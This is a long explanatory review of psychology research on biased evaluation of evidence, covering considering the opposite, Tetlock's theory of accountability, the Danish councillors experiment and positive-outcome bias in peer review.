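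A reviewer who likes a study's result might have to list ten ways in which its method could have misled the researchers. The reviewer finds four, two of them serious, and struggles to think of more. The two serious flaws should lower the rating, but the reviewer may conclude from this difficulty that the study has passed a tough examination, and rate it higher than before.

If an expert searches hard for flaws in a study and finds none, that is some evidence that the study is good. But it is a mistake to infer quality when the difficulty comes from the number of flaws requested, because the reviewer would have failed to find ten in almost any study.

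People can run out of opposing arguments quickly. The experts in the car experiment each had more than five years' experience, could see the car, and were not asked for a set number of arguments. On average they gave 2.67 arguments against the high price and only 1.33 against the low one, which was close to what a dealer would actually have paid. So even three reasons may be too many to ask for when a judgment is nearly right. This might partly explain why writing "at least three" arguments helped so little in the firefighter experiment, though nobody has tested this.

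Difficulty finding support for a belief can also weaken that belief. In the Schiedam experiment, some people who suspected the innocent man had to explain how his alibi supported their view. This was hard to do, which may have made them doubt his guilt. If so, the instruction to look for support worked partly as a debiasing measure, which would help explain why looking for contradictions did no better.

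### What makes success more likely

The safest change is to ask for fewer reasons. Wong chose two because earlier research had found that two were enough to reduce anchoring in managers' judgments. A form could also let reviewers stop when they run out of reasons, so that a blank line doesn't look like a point in the study's favour.

People also seem to need a specific alternative that they find plausible. Hirt and Markman found that explaining any plausible second outcome made predictions less biased, but explaining an implausible one did not. O'Brien found that alternative hypotheses alone did not help. This may be because naming another outcome takes less thought than explaining how it could come about, as Hirt and Markman's participants had to do.

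Research on retracted claims also suggests that the alternative need not be the exact opposite. In *Enhancing misinformation correction*, Siebert and Siebert (2024) gave people a false report that companies with remote workers are more productive, then supplied arguments either that office work is more productive or merely that remote work is not. They found no discernible difference between the two kinds of argument. No group wrote its own arguments, so the experiment shows only that both kinds work when someone else provides them. It may be enough for a reviewer to ask how the study could have produced its result if the claimed effect did not exist.

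Timing probably matters too, because evaluators who have already taken a position have something to defend. An early technique by the psychologist Craig Anderson avoids this by having people explain every possible outcome before they see any evidence, which made them less likely to cling to a claim that the researchers later withdrew. Considering the opposite can still work after people take a position, since O'Brien's participants had already named a suspect when they argued for that person's innocence. But they still had half of the file to read, whereas the German officers looked for contradictions only after they had formed a view and read the crucial new evidence. The two experiments also differ in many other ways, and neither varied the timing on its own, so the case for asking early is reasonable but unproven.

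A single reminder may be too little. The successful 1984 instruction told students to repeat the comparison at each step, and Lenz and colleagues suspect theirs was too brief to change an established habit. Their instruction borrowed two elements from a longer procedure that Dutch police use, in which investigators reconstruct several scenarios and look for evidence that could rule each one out. Lenz and colleagues call for randomized trials of the full procedure.

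After the Schiedam case, Dutch police also introduced a formal devil's advocate, an investigator from outside the team who checks whether the evidence supports the team's theories and whether the team has pursued other leads. The team then doesn't have to think of every objection itself. The research that Lenz and colleagues cite found signs of more critical thinking, but the effects were subtle and depended heavily on how open the team's leader was to criticism.

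## Do people judge more carefully when they must justify themselves to an audience with unknown views?

Accountability is supposed to make people look for objections to their own judgments, because someone may raise them later. But people who expect to justify a judgment can also tell the audience what it wants to hear, or defend their existing view more stubbornly. The psychologist Philip Tetlock developed a theory of when to expect each response.

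### Three responses to accountability

*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) sets out and tests a theory which assumes that people avoid mental effort when they can. People who have not yet taken a position find it easiest to agree with the audience if they know its views. If they don't, they try to anticipate the objections that critics might raise, which Tetlock calls preemptive self-criticism. People who have already committed themselves to a position could look weak if they changed their minds, so they spend most of their effort on reasons why they are right and their critics are wrong, which he calls defensive bolstering.

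Suppose a reviewer has to explain a verdict on a study to a committee. If the chair has already called the study worthless, the reviewer can simply agree. If nobody on the committee has expressed a view, the reviewer has to be ready for questions from both admirers and critics of the study. But a reviewer who praised the study in public last week will probably arrive with a list of its merits.

Tetlock proposed the theory to explain conflicting results. In some earlier experiments accountable people had conformed, in others they had thought more carefully, and in others they had become defensive. The theory also allows for a mix of these responses. Someone facing an audience with unknown views might guess at those views and move towards them while also preparing for objections.

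### The 1989 experiment

Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned 325 people to eight groups and asked them all about four issues: affirmative action quotas, tuition charges at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and capital punishment. One set of participants expected no audience, having been told that their answers were anonymous and would go to another institution for analysis. Everyone else expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some knew nothing about this person's views, while others heard that the person was consistently liberal or consistently conservative.

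The researchers also varied the order of the tasks. Half the groups had five minutes to write down their thoughts about the issues, and then stated their attitudes on 7-point scales. The other groups stated their attitudes first, so they had already committed themselves when they wrote down their thoughts. All accountable participants knew about the conversation before doing either task.

To measure how people thought, the researchers scored the written thoughts for integrative complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. The score depends on differentiation, which is how many distinct sides of a question a person recognises, and on integration, which is how far the person connects them. The paper illustrates this with answers about capital punishment:

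- An answer that scored 1 called the death penalty barbaric, however evil the crime, and professed not to understand why some people find this hard to see.
- One that scored 3 began "I'm of two minds on this issue". The writer felt that some crimes call for the ultimate penalty, but worried about executing an innocent person.
- One that scored 5 explained the disagreement by comparing the viewpoints of victims and criminals. It then supported the death penalty, but only for especially vicious crimes and when there is no doubt about guilt.

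Nobody scored a 7, which required awareness of complex trade-offs between values. The score doesn't depend on which side a person takes, so a supporter and an opponent of the death penalty can get the same score.

The table gives the average complexity of people's thoughts and the average of their stated attitudes. Higher attitude scores are more liberal.

| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, attitudes first | Attitude, thoughts first | Attitude, attitudes first |
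|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Among people who wrote down their thoughts first, those with an unknown audience showed the most complex thinking. Their average score was 2.05, still well below the 3 that the "two minds" answer received. If every answer had scored either 1 or 3, the share recognising more than one side would have risen from 28% with no audience to just over half with an unknown one. The increase in complexity was reliable for three of the four issues, and answers on the fourth, tuition, showed a similar trend.

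Once people had stated an attitude, the effect reversed. Those with an unknown audience showed simpler thinking, scoring 1.39 compared with 1.64 for those with no audience. Commitment simplified people's thinking only when they were also accountable, since the two groups without an audience scored about the same. These simpler thoughts can't have influenced the attitudes, which people had already recorded, but they suggest that a reviewer may not reconsider a verdict while preparing to defend it.

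The researchers had promised everyone that their written thoughts would stay confidential, and the conversation partner was to see only the attitude ratings. This makes it less likely that accountable people just wanted to look thoughtful and didn't really think differently. However, they may also have used the notes to rehearse what they would say.

When people wrote down their thoughts before stating their attitudes, they adapted their answers to an audience whose views they knew. Those who expected a liberal listener gave answers 0.69 points more liberal than people with no audience, and those who expected a conservative gave answers 0.43 points more conservative. People who stated their attitudes first did not shift reliably towards either audience, even though they also knew whom they would be talking to.

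Tetlock and colleagues had not expected this, because if agreeing with the audience takes no effort, people should do it whether or not they have time to think. They concluded that participants had used the five minutes to imagine the other person's point of view and had partly adopted it. So when reviewers know what their audience believes, giving them more time to think could make them conform more.

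An unknown audience hardly changed people's attitudes. The researchers had considered that people might avoid disagreement by choosing answers near 4, the middle of the scale. If everyone had moved halfway there, the average would have fallen from 4.80 to 4.40, but it fell only to 4.68. The unknown audience therefore seems to have affected people's reasoning more than their conclusions.

### Complex thinking and even scrutiny

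All of this is indirect evidence about asymmetric scrutiny, because people can think in complex ways and still be one-sided. A reviewer might write that a study whose result they welcome has a small sample but excellent measurements, and that a study whose result they dislike has a large sample but poor measurements. Both comments recognise a strength and a weakness, but the reviewer could still let the strength decide the first rating and the weakness decide the second.

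A second measure in the 1989 experiment comes closer to measuring evenness. The researchers classified each thought as liberal, conservative or neutral, then calculated the share of a person's thoughts that belonged to whichever political side had more. A share of 1 means every thought favoured the same side. Among people who wrote down their thoughts first, the average share was 0.82 with no audience and 0.75 with an unknown one, so the unknown audience made thoughts slightly more balanced. On average, people with an unknown audience listed 1.64 liberal thoughts and 0.89 conservative ones, compared with 1.75 and 0.78 for people with no audience.

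Participants who expected a conservative audience had an average share of 0.74, which is about as balanced as the result for an unknown audience. Most participants leaned liberal, so many in this group were preparing to meet an opponent. Arranging a meeting with a known opponent could therefore encourage balanced thinking, but people in this group also moved their stated attitudes towards the opponent's, while those who expected an unknown audience did not.

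Tetlock's theory gives a reason to expect more even ratings of evidence. A reviewer about to praise a welcome study would have to prepare for a critic who asks about its flaws, and a reviewer about to dismiss an unwelcome study would have to prepare for someone who points out its strengths. An unknown audience could therefore lower ratings of welcome studies and raise ratings of unwelcome ones, without reviewers needing to know which way they were biased. In the experiments on considering the opposite, by contrast, researchers often had to tell people which side to argue.

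The 1989 experiment could not test this prediction because nobody in it rated a study. An experiment on how Danish politicians interpret evidence comes closer to a direct test, and asking them to justify themselves made their bias worse.

### First impressions and overconfidence

Other experiments tested whether accountable people also judge better. In 1983, Tetlock used a simulated trial to study people's tendency to give too much weight to the evidence they see first. Tetlock and Boettger's *Accountability* (1989) reports that accountability eliminated this tendency and improved people's memory of the evidence. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's early work, this happened only when people knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict.

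This result is more relevant to uneven scrutiny than a complexity score is. A juror who decides early that the defendant is guilty may discount later evidence of innocence, much as a believer discounts an unwelcome study. However, Tetlock's participants formed their impressions during the task, and a long-held belief may be harder to set aside.

Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, measured the accuracy of people's judgments. They showed participants how real people had answered 16 items of a personality test, and asked them to predict the same people's answers to another 16. Before seeing the first set of answers, some participants learned that they would have to justify their predictions. Others learned this only after seeing those answers, and the rest expected to remain anonymous. Those who knew in advance formed more complex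 impressions and made more accurate predictions than either of the other groups, and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

Announcing accountability early seems to have helped by changing how people took in the evidence. If accountability had only made people careful about what they said, a late announcement should have helped as much as an early one, because both groups knew they were accountable when they made their predictions. Tetlock and Boettger add that more complex thinking accounted for the improvements in both accuracy and confidence.

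Tetlock and colleagues note that accountability reduced overconfidence, whereas making the task seem more important has increased it. Financial incentives have likewise done little to reduce bias, since trying harder does not by itself make people think about what someone else would ask.

Still, the participants in Tetlock and Kim's experiment had no reason to want a stranger to answer a personality test in a particular way. They could improve by using more of the information in front of them. That doesn't always help. Tetlock and Boettger found that accountable people also paid more attention to irrelevant details. A reviewer who takes everything into account may weigh the prestige of the researchers' university as well as the size of their sample.

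### Marking one's own work

People have a stake in how good their own work looks. In *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues (2002) asked students to write a one-page essay on whether the United States should explore Mars, then grade their own essays for qualities such as clarity and logic. Before grading, some students learned that they would have to defend their grades to Chris Becker, a graduate student and prize-winning writer. They did not know whether he would like the essay. The others believed their grades were anonymous.

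Students who expected to defend their grades gave themselves an average of 6.31 on a 9-point scale, compared with 6.82 for the others. The difference was much larger in a second experiment, at 7.71 against 9.43 on an 11-point scale. In that experiment, Becker was a literary star for some students and a pupil at the local high school for others. Accountability lowered the grades with both versions of Becker, and the researchers found no reliable difference in the size of the effect.

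The last two experiments tested possible causes, again using 11-point scales. In the third, students who had to defend their grades in person gave themselves 7.21. Those who had to defend them anonymously in writing gave themselves 7.94, which was not reliably different from the 8.27 of students who didn't have to defend them. Sedikides and colleagues concluded that accountability works because people can be identified. That may be right, but the anonymous students also felt less accountable. When asked, 21 of 49 didn't think they would have to justify their grades, compared with 5 of 45 in the group that expected to meet Becker.

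In the fourth experiment, some students heard that Becker was very judgmental and would go through every sentence, and others heard that Becker was relaxed and would not form an opinion of the essay. Students who had to defend their grades to the judgmental Becker gave themselves 6.37, while those who had to defend them to the relaxed Becker gave themselves 7.78, about the same as students who had nothing to defend. Accountability may therefore have little effect when people don't expect their audience to find fault.

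However, the grades in the fourth experiment may have been low because students knew that Becker was harsh and were agreeing in advance with a harsh verdict. That would be Tetlock's first response, not his second, which is preparing for unknown objections. But students who expected a judgmental reader said they were thinking more about their weaknesses as writers, which is consistent with sincere self-criticism.

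It is also unclear whether the lower grades were more accurate, because the researchers did not compare them with an independent assessment of the essays. Some students may have thought their essay was excellent but given it a lower grade to avoid looking conceited. Sedikides and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate a change in self-image from a change in what people are willing to admit.

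Grading one's own essay is comparable to judging a study with welcome results. If people grade their own essays less generously because they have to justify the grade, accountability may also make them less likely to accept welcome results uncritically. Asymmetric scrutiny also includes harshness towards unwelcome results, but the experiments didn't test anything comparable to that.

### An experiment that found no benefit

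Accountability made no difference in an experiment with 100 players of ultimate frisbee, a team sport played with a flying disc. In the doctoral thesis *Order effects in assessments of sporting ability*, Smith (2009) had them watch eight clips of another player and then rate that player's ability. Half saw the successful attempts first, and the other half saw the same clips with the failures first. Those who saw the successes first gave higher ratings.

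Smith asked some participants to imagine that they were selecting players for a club and to write a short paragraph supporting their ratings, which would go to the player as feedback. The order of the clips affected their ratings as much as everyone else's. This seems to contradict Tetlock's result on first impressions, but Smith doubts that the participants felt accountable. They knew they would not have to defend their opinions to anyone directly, and they reported no more effort or motivation than the others. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

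Auditors have responded better to stronger demands. Smith cites one experiment in which auditors were told they might have to explain their judgments at a conference, and another in which they had to justify their opinion in writing to a senior partner. In both, the order of the evidence no longer affected their judgments. The contrast suggests that a "reasons for rating" box will make reviewers feel accountable only if they believe someone will question what they write in it.

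Smith also compared players who said they had put a lot of effort into the ratings with those who reported less. First impressions influenced both groups. In another experiment in the thesis, which asked for a single rating at the end, only the players who generally enjoyed thinking hard showed the effect. Smith suggests that they formed a strong early opinion and then used their effort to justify it. In the first experiment, rating the player after every clip removed the effect without any audience.

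### What kind of audience helps?

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research to find out when accountability reduces bias, when it does nothing and when it makes bias worse. They conclude that it is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking under these conditions:

- People learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion.
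- They don't know the audience's views.
- The audience is reasonably well informed and wants an accurate answer.
- It is interested in how people reached their judgment, and not just in what they decided.
- It has a legitimate reason to ask.

Few real arrangements meet all of these conditions. In an interview, *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment, and that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" make people more self-critical and more resistant to bias. He also stressed that people need to respect the audience and must not feel pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

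Some benefits appear without all the favourable circumstances on the list. In the 1989 experiment, people thought in more complex ways even though their audience was just another participant, whom nobody had described as well informed or interested in accuracy. The high-school pupil in the second essay experiment was not an expert either. The case for advance notice is stronger, because Tetlock and Kim varied the timing and found that late accountability did not help.

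*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) reports an exception to the preference for asking about process. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, some people had to answer for how they made their forecasts, some for their accuracy, and some for both. Those who answered for accuracy forecast better than those who answered for process, and the gap grew over time. However, those who answered for process shared their knowledge more effectively.

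Forecasters eventually find out whether they were right. Reviewers who rate a study's methods may wait years for a replication, or never get one, so it is difficult to hold them to account for accuracy. An audience can ask most of them only about how they reached their ratings. The tournament suggests that the ratings would be worth keeping and checking where a later result could show who was right.

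In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter in a National Academies volume, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) later considered how to apply this research to intelligence agencies. They point out that audiences differ in many other ways, such as status and tolerance of dissent. They say accountability is no panacea and call for carefully controlled field trials to establish whether the benefits of a new system outweigh its side effects.

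Keeping the audience's views unknown may be the hardest condition to meet inside an organisation. Colleagues learn each other's opinions, and people who care what an audience thinks will try to find out. Tetlock told Beck that politicians spend a great deal of time with pollsters for this reason. He has recommended further study of multiple advocacy, an idea of the political scientist Alexander George. Advocates from different parts of an organisation argue their cases in a structured, balanced debate, and the leaders who will make the decision keep their views to themselves.

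## When does having to justify a judgment make bias worse?

Politicians constantly have to justify their judgments in debates, committee meetings and interviews. In *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, Christensen and Moynihan (2020) found that a demand for justification increased the influence of Danish councillors' politics on how they read a simple table. The researchers had expected it to make politicians fairer judges of evidence. The demand did seem to help ordinary citizens.

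### The Danish experiment

Danish city councils are responsible for elder care, and political parties have argued for more than two decades about whether private companies should provide such public services. The researchers showed people a table of user satisfaction with two elder care suppliers and asked which performed better. The table gave only raw numbers, so people had to work out the satisfaction rates themselves. One supplier's rate was 83.0% and the other's was 74.7%.

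Participants first answered three questions about whether they preferred public or private services. Some then saw figures for two suppliers labelled A and B, while others saw the same figures with one supplier labelled municipal and the other private. The researchers switched the figures so that the municipal supplier did better for some people and the private one for others.

The participants were 2,109 members of the public and 889 of the country's 2,445 councillors. Their attitudes made no clear difference to their answers when the labels were A and B, but made a large difference when the table showed the real labels. Some participants learned, before seeing the table with the real labels, that they would also have to write an argument for their answer, suitable for a discussion with someone who thought the other supplier was better.

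The table below gives the estimated chance of a correct answer for people whose attitudes clashed most with the result and for those whose attitudes matched it best.

| Group | Had to justify answer | Unwelcome result | Welcome result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Councillors | No | 57% | 92% | 35 points |
| Councillors | Yes | 44% | 98% | 54 points |
| Public | No | 32% | 83% | 51 points |
| Public | Yes | 47% | 81% | 34 points |

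The gap is a version of the asymmetry score. Among councillors it grew by 19 points, 13 of which came from more mistakes about unwelcome results. The councillors who most disliked the result and had to justify their answer were right less than 50% of the time, which is worse than chance. Among the public the gap shrank by 17 points, almost entirely because people made fewer mistakes about unwelcome results.

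The increase among councillors was statistically significant. The reduction among the public was not quite significant (p = 0.09) and may be due to chance. But the difference between the two groups' reactions was significant, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the requirement affected councillors and the public differently. The percentages describe people at the extremes of the attitude scale, and the effect on moderates would have been smaller.

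This comes closest to a direct test of accountability with professionals, although participants had to identify a result instead of rating a method. It also leaves less room to defend extra doubt about surprising results as reasonable, because a rate of 83% is higher than one of 75% whatever the reader believed beforehand.

A councillor who gave the wrong answer, though, could have worked out both percentages correctly and decided that satisfaction was not what mattered most. The written arguments suggest that some did. Experienced councillors tended to cite the satisfaction figures when they liked the result, and more often brought up local conditions, such as fairness or staff training, when they disliked it. Any of these points may be sensible, but a councillor who raises them only against unwelcome figures is still scrutinising the evidence unevenly.

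### Why it backfired with councillors

The councillors do not seem to have been lazy. In a separate experiment about schools, Christensen and Moynihan had 718 councillors and 1,063 members of the public click on boxes to reveal information about a public and a private school. Councillors who had to justify their choice kept the boxes open for 29.3 seconds on average, compared with 24.3 seconds for those who didn't. The public's time rose from 14.4 to 16.5 seconds, but this increase just missed statistical significance. Some of the councillors' extra time may have gone into working out how to defend the answer they wanted. The two experiments with councillors took place two years apart, so they can't show whether those who looked longest were also the most biased.

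Having to justify their judgments made bias worse among councillors who had been in office for at least five years, but had no detectable effect on the 39% who had first won a seat the year before. Christensen and Moynihan suggest that politicians learn on the job to defend their positions, because voters and allies punish those who change their minds.

The researchers also considered whether people who care a lot about politics are both more stubborn and more likely to run for office. If so, the most politically interested members of the public should have reacted like the councillors. Instead, these people accounted for most of the improvement among the public. That counts against the idea, but they had not designed the study to explain the difference. There were also fewer newcomers, which made any effect on them harder to detect, and politicians who win re-election may differ from those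 who lose or quit.

The result fits Tetlock's theory that people who have committed to a position put their effort into defending it. The councillors learned before seeing the table that they would have to justify their answers, which is the timing Lerner and Tetlock recommend. But many of them had taken a side on private care years earlier, so the survey could not have warned them before they committed.

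The imagined audience was also a known opponent, who would favour whichever supplier the participant did not choose. Participants therefore couldn't gain approval by agreeing, and had little reason to wonder which objections might come up. They were asked what they would emphasise "to persuade the other person that your evaluation is correct", which is close to a request for defensive bolstering. An audience with unknown views, who might have challenged either answer, could have had a better effect, but the experiment did not include one. The wording can't be the whole explanation, because members of the public read the same words and, if anything, became less biased.

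An American experiment supports the more hopeful result for the public, that having to justify an opinion can reduce bias. People often support a policy because their party does. In *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion*, Bolsen, Druckman and Cook (2014) asked people whether they supported an energy law, and varied what they heard about which parties endorsed it. The researchers encouraged some participants to form an accurate opinion by leading them to expect that they would have to justify it. Party endorsements had less influence on these participants.

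The effect may depend on exactly what people are asked to do. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge had earlier asked people to read political arguments even-handedly so that they could explain the issue to other students, and the participants were still biased. Bolsen and colleagues suspect that those participants only prepared to pass on some facts, and so didn't examine their own opinions. The experiment by Bolsen and colleagues is an indirect test, since it measured support for a law and not how people judged evidence. Its participants also had no voters to answer to, so it doesn't contradict the finding about councillors.

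### Giving weight to irrelevant details

Accountability can make judgment worse even when people have no stake in the answer. For example, it can strengthen the dilution effect, in which irrelevant information weakens the influence of relevant information.

Tetlock and Boettger asked 160 students to predict the college grades of a student called Robert. Some learned only how many hours a week he studied, which was either 3 or 31. Others also read details that an earlier group had judged useless for predicting grades, such as that Robert was cheerful, sometimes played tennis and had never dated anyone for more than two months. In a second task, participants estimated how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser, again with or without irrelevant details. Half the participants expected the researchers to interview them about their judgments afterwards.

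The table shows how far the average prediction was from the value participants were told to choose if they had no basis for a prediction.

| Task | Accountable | Relevant facts only | With irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades | No | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Grades | Yes | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| Child abuse | No | 2.35 | 1.45 |
| Child abuse | Yes | 2.55 | 0.45 |

The irrelevant details made everyone's predictions less extreme, but they affected accountable people much more. Accountable people's predictions moved about 82% of the way back to the neutral value in both tasks, while other people's moved 45% in one task and 38% in the other.

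When accountable people had only relevant facts, their predictions were no more cautious than anyone else's. When they received additional relevant facts that pointed the same way, they made more extreme predictions than people who were not accountable, which suggests they weren't just playing safe. Tetlock and Boettger conclude that accountability made people use more of the information without making them better at telling which parts were useful. In their notes, accountable participants tried hard to use the facts they were given. One took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, and so of poor grades. Another decided that he had a lot of energy because he played sports, and so would do well.

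A possible objection is that people reasonably assume a researcher wouldn't mention Robert's tennis unless it mattered. Tetlock and Boettger had tried to prevent this assumption by telling participants that they might not find the information useful. But someone who expects an interview may still feel obliged to have an opinion on everything in the file.

The experiment tests asymmetric scrutiny only indirectly. But if pages of irrelevant background pull the ratings of both strong and weak methods towards the middle, reviews get worse in a way that the asymmetry score doesn't detect. Irrelevant details also give a reviewer who dislikes a result more to criticize.

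### Pleasing the people who matter

Most professionals answer to particular people, and usually know what those people respect. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) studied how this affects judgment at several advertising agencies. Staff first gave their private opinions of 12 ads, then received consumer research and predicted how much consumers would like each ad. Some expected to have to justify their predictions.

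Accountability made research and account staff, whose supervisors tend to favour numbers and analysis, rely more on the research. It made creative staff, whose department values empathy and personal judgment, rely on it less. Brown calls this policy bolstering, because people defended their own group's way of making decisions. Accountability can therefore make it harder for a mixed team to agree.

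Accountability had some benefits. Accountable people paid close attention to the research, and gave more weight to their own judgment when the research was a poor guide to what consumers would like. But accountability also made people more confident, whether or not their predictions were accurate, whereas in Tetlock and Boettger's experiment it had made students slightly less confident. The agency staff may have felt more confident because they had found an argument that their colleagues would accept, although the experiment doesn't establish this.

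This too is an indirect test, because the agency staff weren't judging whether a result was welcome. But it suggests that a reviewer can be biased without favouring any particular result. A statistician and a clinician on the same panel may each demand the kind of evidence their colleagues trust. If one kind of evidence usually supports one side of a dispute, a preference for it will look like a preference for that side.

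### Answering for the process or the outcome

Process accountability requires people to explain how they reached a decision, while outcome accountability makes them answer for how it turned out. Researchers have often considered process accountability safer, partly because of a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw on escalating commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing project. People who had to account for their decision process did this less, whereas those who had to account for the outcome tended to do it more.

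A manager judged only by results may see more investment as the last chance to avoid failure, while one who must explain their reasoning can defend a decision to stop.

However, the result has not replicated. FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, records one replication attempt in its entry on *Deescalation strategies* and lists it as a failure. In that attempt, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and found no effect of either kind of accountability. They then ran a second experiment with more participants and a stronger demand for accountability, and again found no effect. In *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?*, Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023) ran two experiments and found that neither process nor outcome accountability affected people's tendency to give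 more weight to losses than to gains.

Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates compared the two kinds of accountability in 1996, using judgments of probability. Their work is commonly cited for the claim that accountability can improve calibration, meaning that events people call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. It is also cited for the claim that answering for outcomes can make people's thinking less complex. Both claims bear only indirectly on asymmetric scrutiny, because a well-calibrated forecaster may still be harder on unwelcome studies.

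Later research suggests that the benefit of process accountability depends on the task. In three studies reported in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) asked people to make judgments from several pieces of information. People held accountable for their process did better than those held accountable for the outcome when each piece of information counted separately, but not when the meaning of one piece depended on the others. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reports no benefit.

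Rating a study's methods is often the harder kind of task. A sample of 40 may be enough if the measurements are precise and the effect is large, but far too small if the measurements are noisy and the effect is small. Reviewers who have to explain their process may be tempted to score sample size and measurement separately, because separate scores are easier to defend.

Both kinds of accountability can also go wrong when people learn what their audience checks. Tetlock and Mellers warn that process accountability can turn into a ritual in which analysts spend their effort on looking rigorous. Under outcome accountability, people may manipulate the results they are judged on. When the food company Heinz paid managers bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, managers shifted the timing of shipments and paid in advance for services to keep earnings growing. Intelligence analysts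 scored for accuracy could likewise take on more easy questions. Tetlock and Mellers therefore take hybrid systems seriously, such as the rules at some financial firms that reward profits but limit the risks employees may take to earn them.

Process accountability can also fail to correct asymmetric scrutiny. An audience that hears a sound reason for one low rating can't tell whether the reviewer would have forgiven the same flaw in a study whose results they liked, unless it also asks about the reviewer's other ratings.

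### How typical are these failures?

The councillors' reaction is unusual, since most experiments on accountability have had more encouraging results. In *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) reviewed 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016, and found that accountability had many desirable effects on how people make decisions and behave.

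However, the review does not show that accountability will usually help in practice. About 83% of the research took place in laboratories, and 73% used students, who seldom have a reputation at stake. The review also probably includes too many successes, because journals have tended to prefer positive results. It includes Simonson and Staw's experiment but not the failed replication, which came out two years after the review.

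The review's way of summarising effects can also hide harm. According to Aleksovska's supplement, the reviewers scored each test of an effect as 1 if the effect was positive, −1 if it was negative and 0 if there was none, then averaged the scores. Two positive results and one null result give 0.67, regardless of how many people took part or how large the effects were. An experiment that found a small benefit for students would therefore cancel out one that found serious harm among politicians.

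Large tests in workplaces are rare. *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* describes a trial in which 3,266 managers at one company rated 17,149 employees. The researchers found no evidence that accountability narrowed the gap between the ratings of white and minority employees. The trial is only an indirect test, but the researchers don't think a lack of participants or inattentive managers explains the result.

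### Specialists with a stake in the answer

Some professionals appear to respond better to accountability than the councillors did. Accountable Governance, a research site at Utrecht University, describes an experiment in which professional regulators and students judged a case with conflicting and incomplete information. Accountability appeared to improve the regulators' recall of the facts and to stop them from giving too much weight to what they had read last. Auditors, who are among the most-studied professionals, have also responded well in some experiments. More than 20 of the 211 articles in the 2019 review mention auditors or auditing in their titles.

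The difference may lie in what people's audiences punish. Auditors can lose their careers for ignoring bad news about a client, while politicians may lose elections for accepting bad news about a favourite policy. Christensen and Moynihan point to research in which judges and lawyers, whose jobs require them to set their politics aside, were less biased than the public when evaluating legal information. They also cite a study of letters that made US state legislators answer for accuracy too, by warning them that false statements could damage their reputations and election prospects. Legislators who received the letters were later less likely to get a bad rating from fact-checkers.

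Having to justify a judgment could make scientists and other technical specialists either less biased or more. Their profession expects them to follow the evidence, but they may also have published a theory, built a product or told colleagues what a study would find. Asking them to "defend your rating" then resembles the request that made the councillors more biased, and their expertise gives them better arguments for defending their ratings. None of these experiments had specialists rate the methods of studies that threatened their own published claims, so the size of the danger is unknown. But it is reason enough to choose reviewers who haven't taken a public position where possible, and not to rely on accountability alone when they have. In that case, the audience should at least make it safe for reviewers to change their minds, and ask what would have changed the rating as well as what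 supports it.

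## How do registered reports and results-blind review work, and which bias do they remove?

Results-blind review hides a study's results from evaluators, and in a registered report the review starts before any results exist. Both formats grew out of concern about journals' preference for positive findings (an effect) over null results (no effect). Accountability and considering the opposite, by contrast, let evaluators see the results and are meant to help them use that information better.

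### Reviewers and positive findings

Emerson, Warme, Wolf and colleagues (2010), in *Testing for the presence of positive-outcome bias in peer review*, wrote two versions of a paper about an invented clinical trial and sent them to reviewers for two orthopaedic journals. According to *Journal bias*, a Science News report from the conference where the team presented the results, the trial concerned patients having joint replacements or spine surgery. All of them received antibiotics before the operation, and half continued to receive them for another 24 hours afterwards. One treatment worked better than the other in the first version of the paper, but there was no clear difference in the second. The versions were otherwise identical, including five deliberate errors. The team had chosen a question whose answer would matter equally to patients either way.

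Of 238 reviewers, 210 returned a review. The table gives the main results, which EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* summarises for journal editors.

| | Positive version | No-difference version |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers recommending publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Average number of errors found, out of five | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Average score for the methods | 8.24 | 7.53 |

The methods sections were identical, so the asymmetry score is 8.24 − 7.53 = 0.71. Reviewers showed this bias even though they knew they might receive a test paper that year. The gap in recommendations came mainly from one journal (98% against 71%). The gap at the other journal (97% against 90%) could be chance.

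Reviewers of the no-difference version found twice as many errors as the other reviewers, but still only 17% of the total. A remedy that made every reviewer as careful as they were would still leave most of the errors undetected.

Some extra caution about null results is reasonable. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* (Button, Bal and colleagues, 2016) explains that a study with low statistical power will often miss a real effect. Reviewers therefore treat a small sample as a serious flaw in a null study, but may admire a positive study for finding an effect despite it.

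That admiration is a mistake, because positive findings are more likely to be false when studies have low power. Suppose that half of the effects researchers look for are real, and that 5% of tests of unreal effects come out positive by chance. About 6% of positive findings are then false if studies have 80% power, compared with 20% if they have 20% power. Small samples reduce power, so they are a reason to doubt positive results as well as negative ones.

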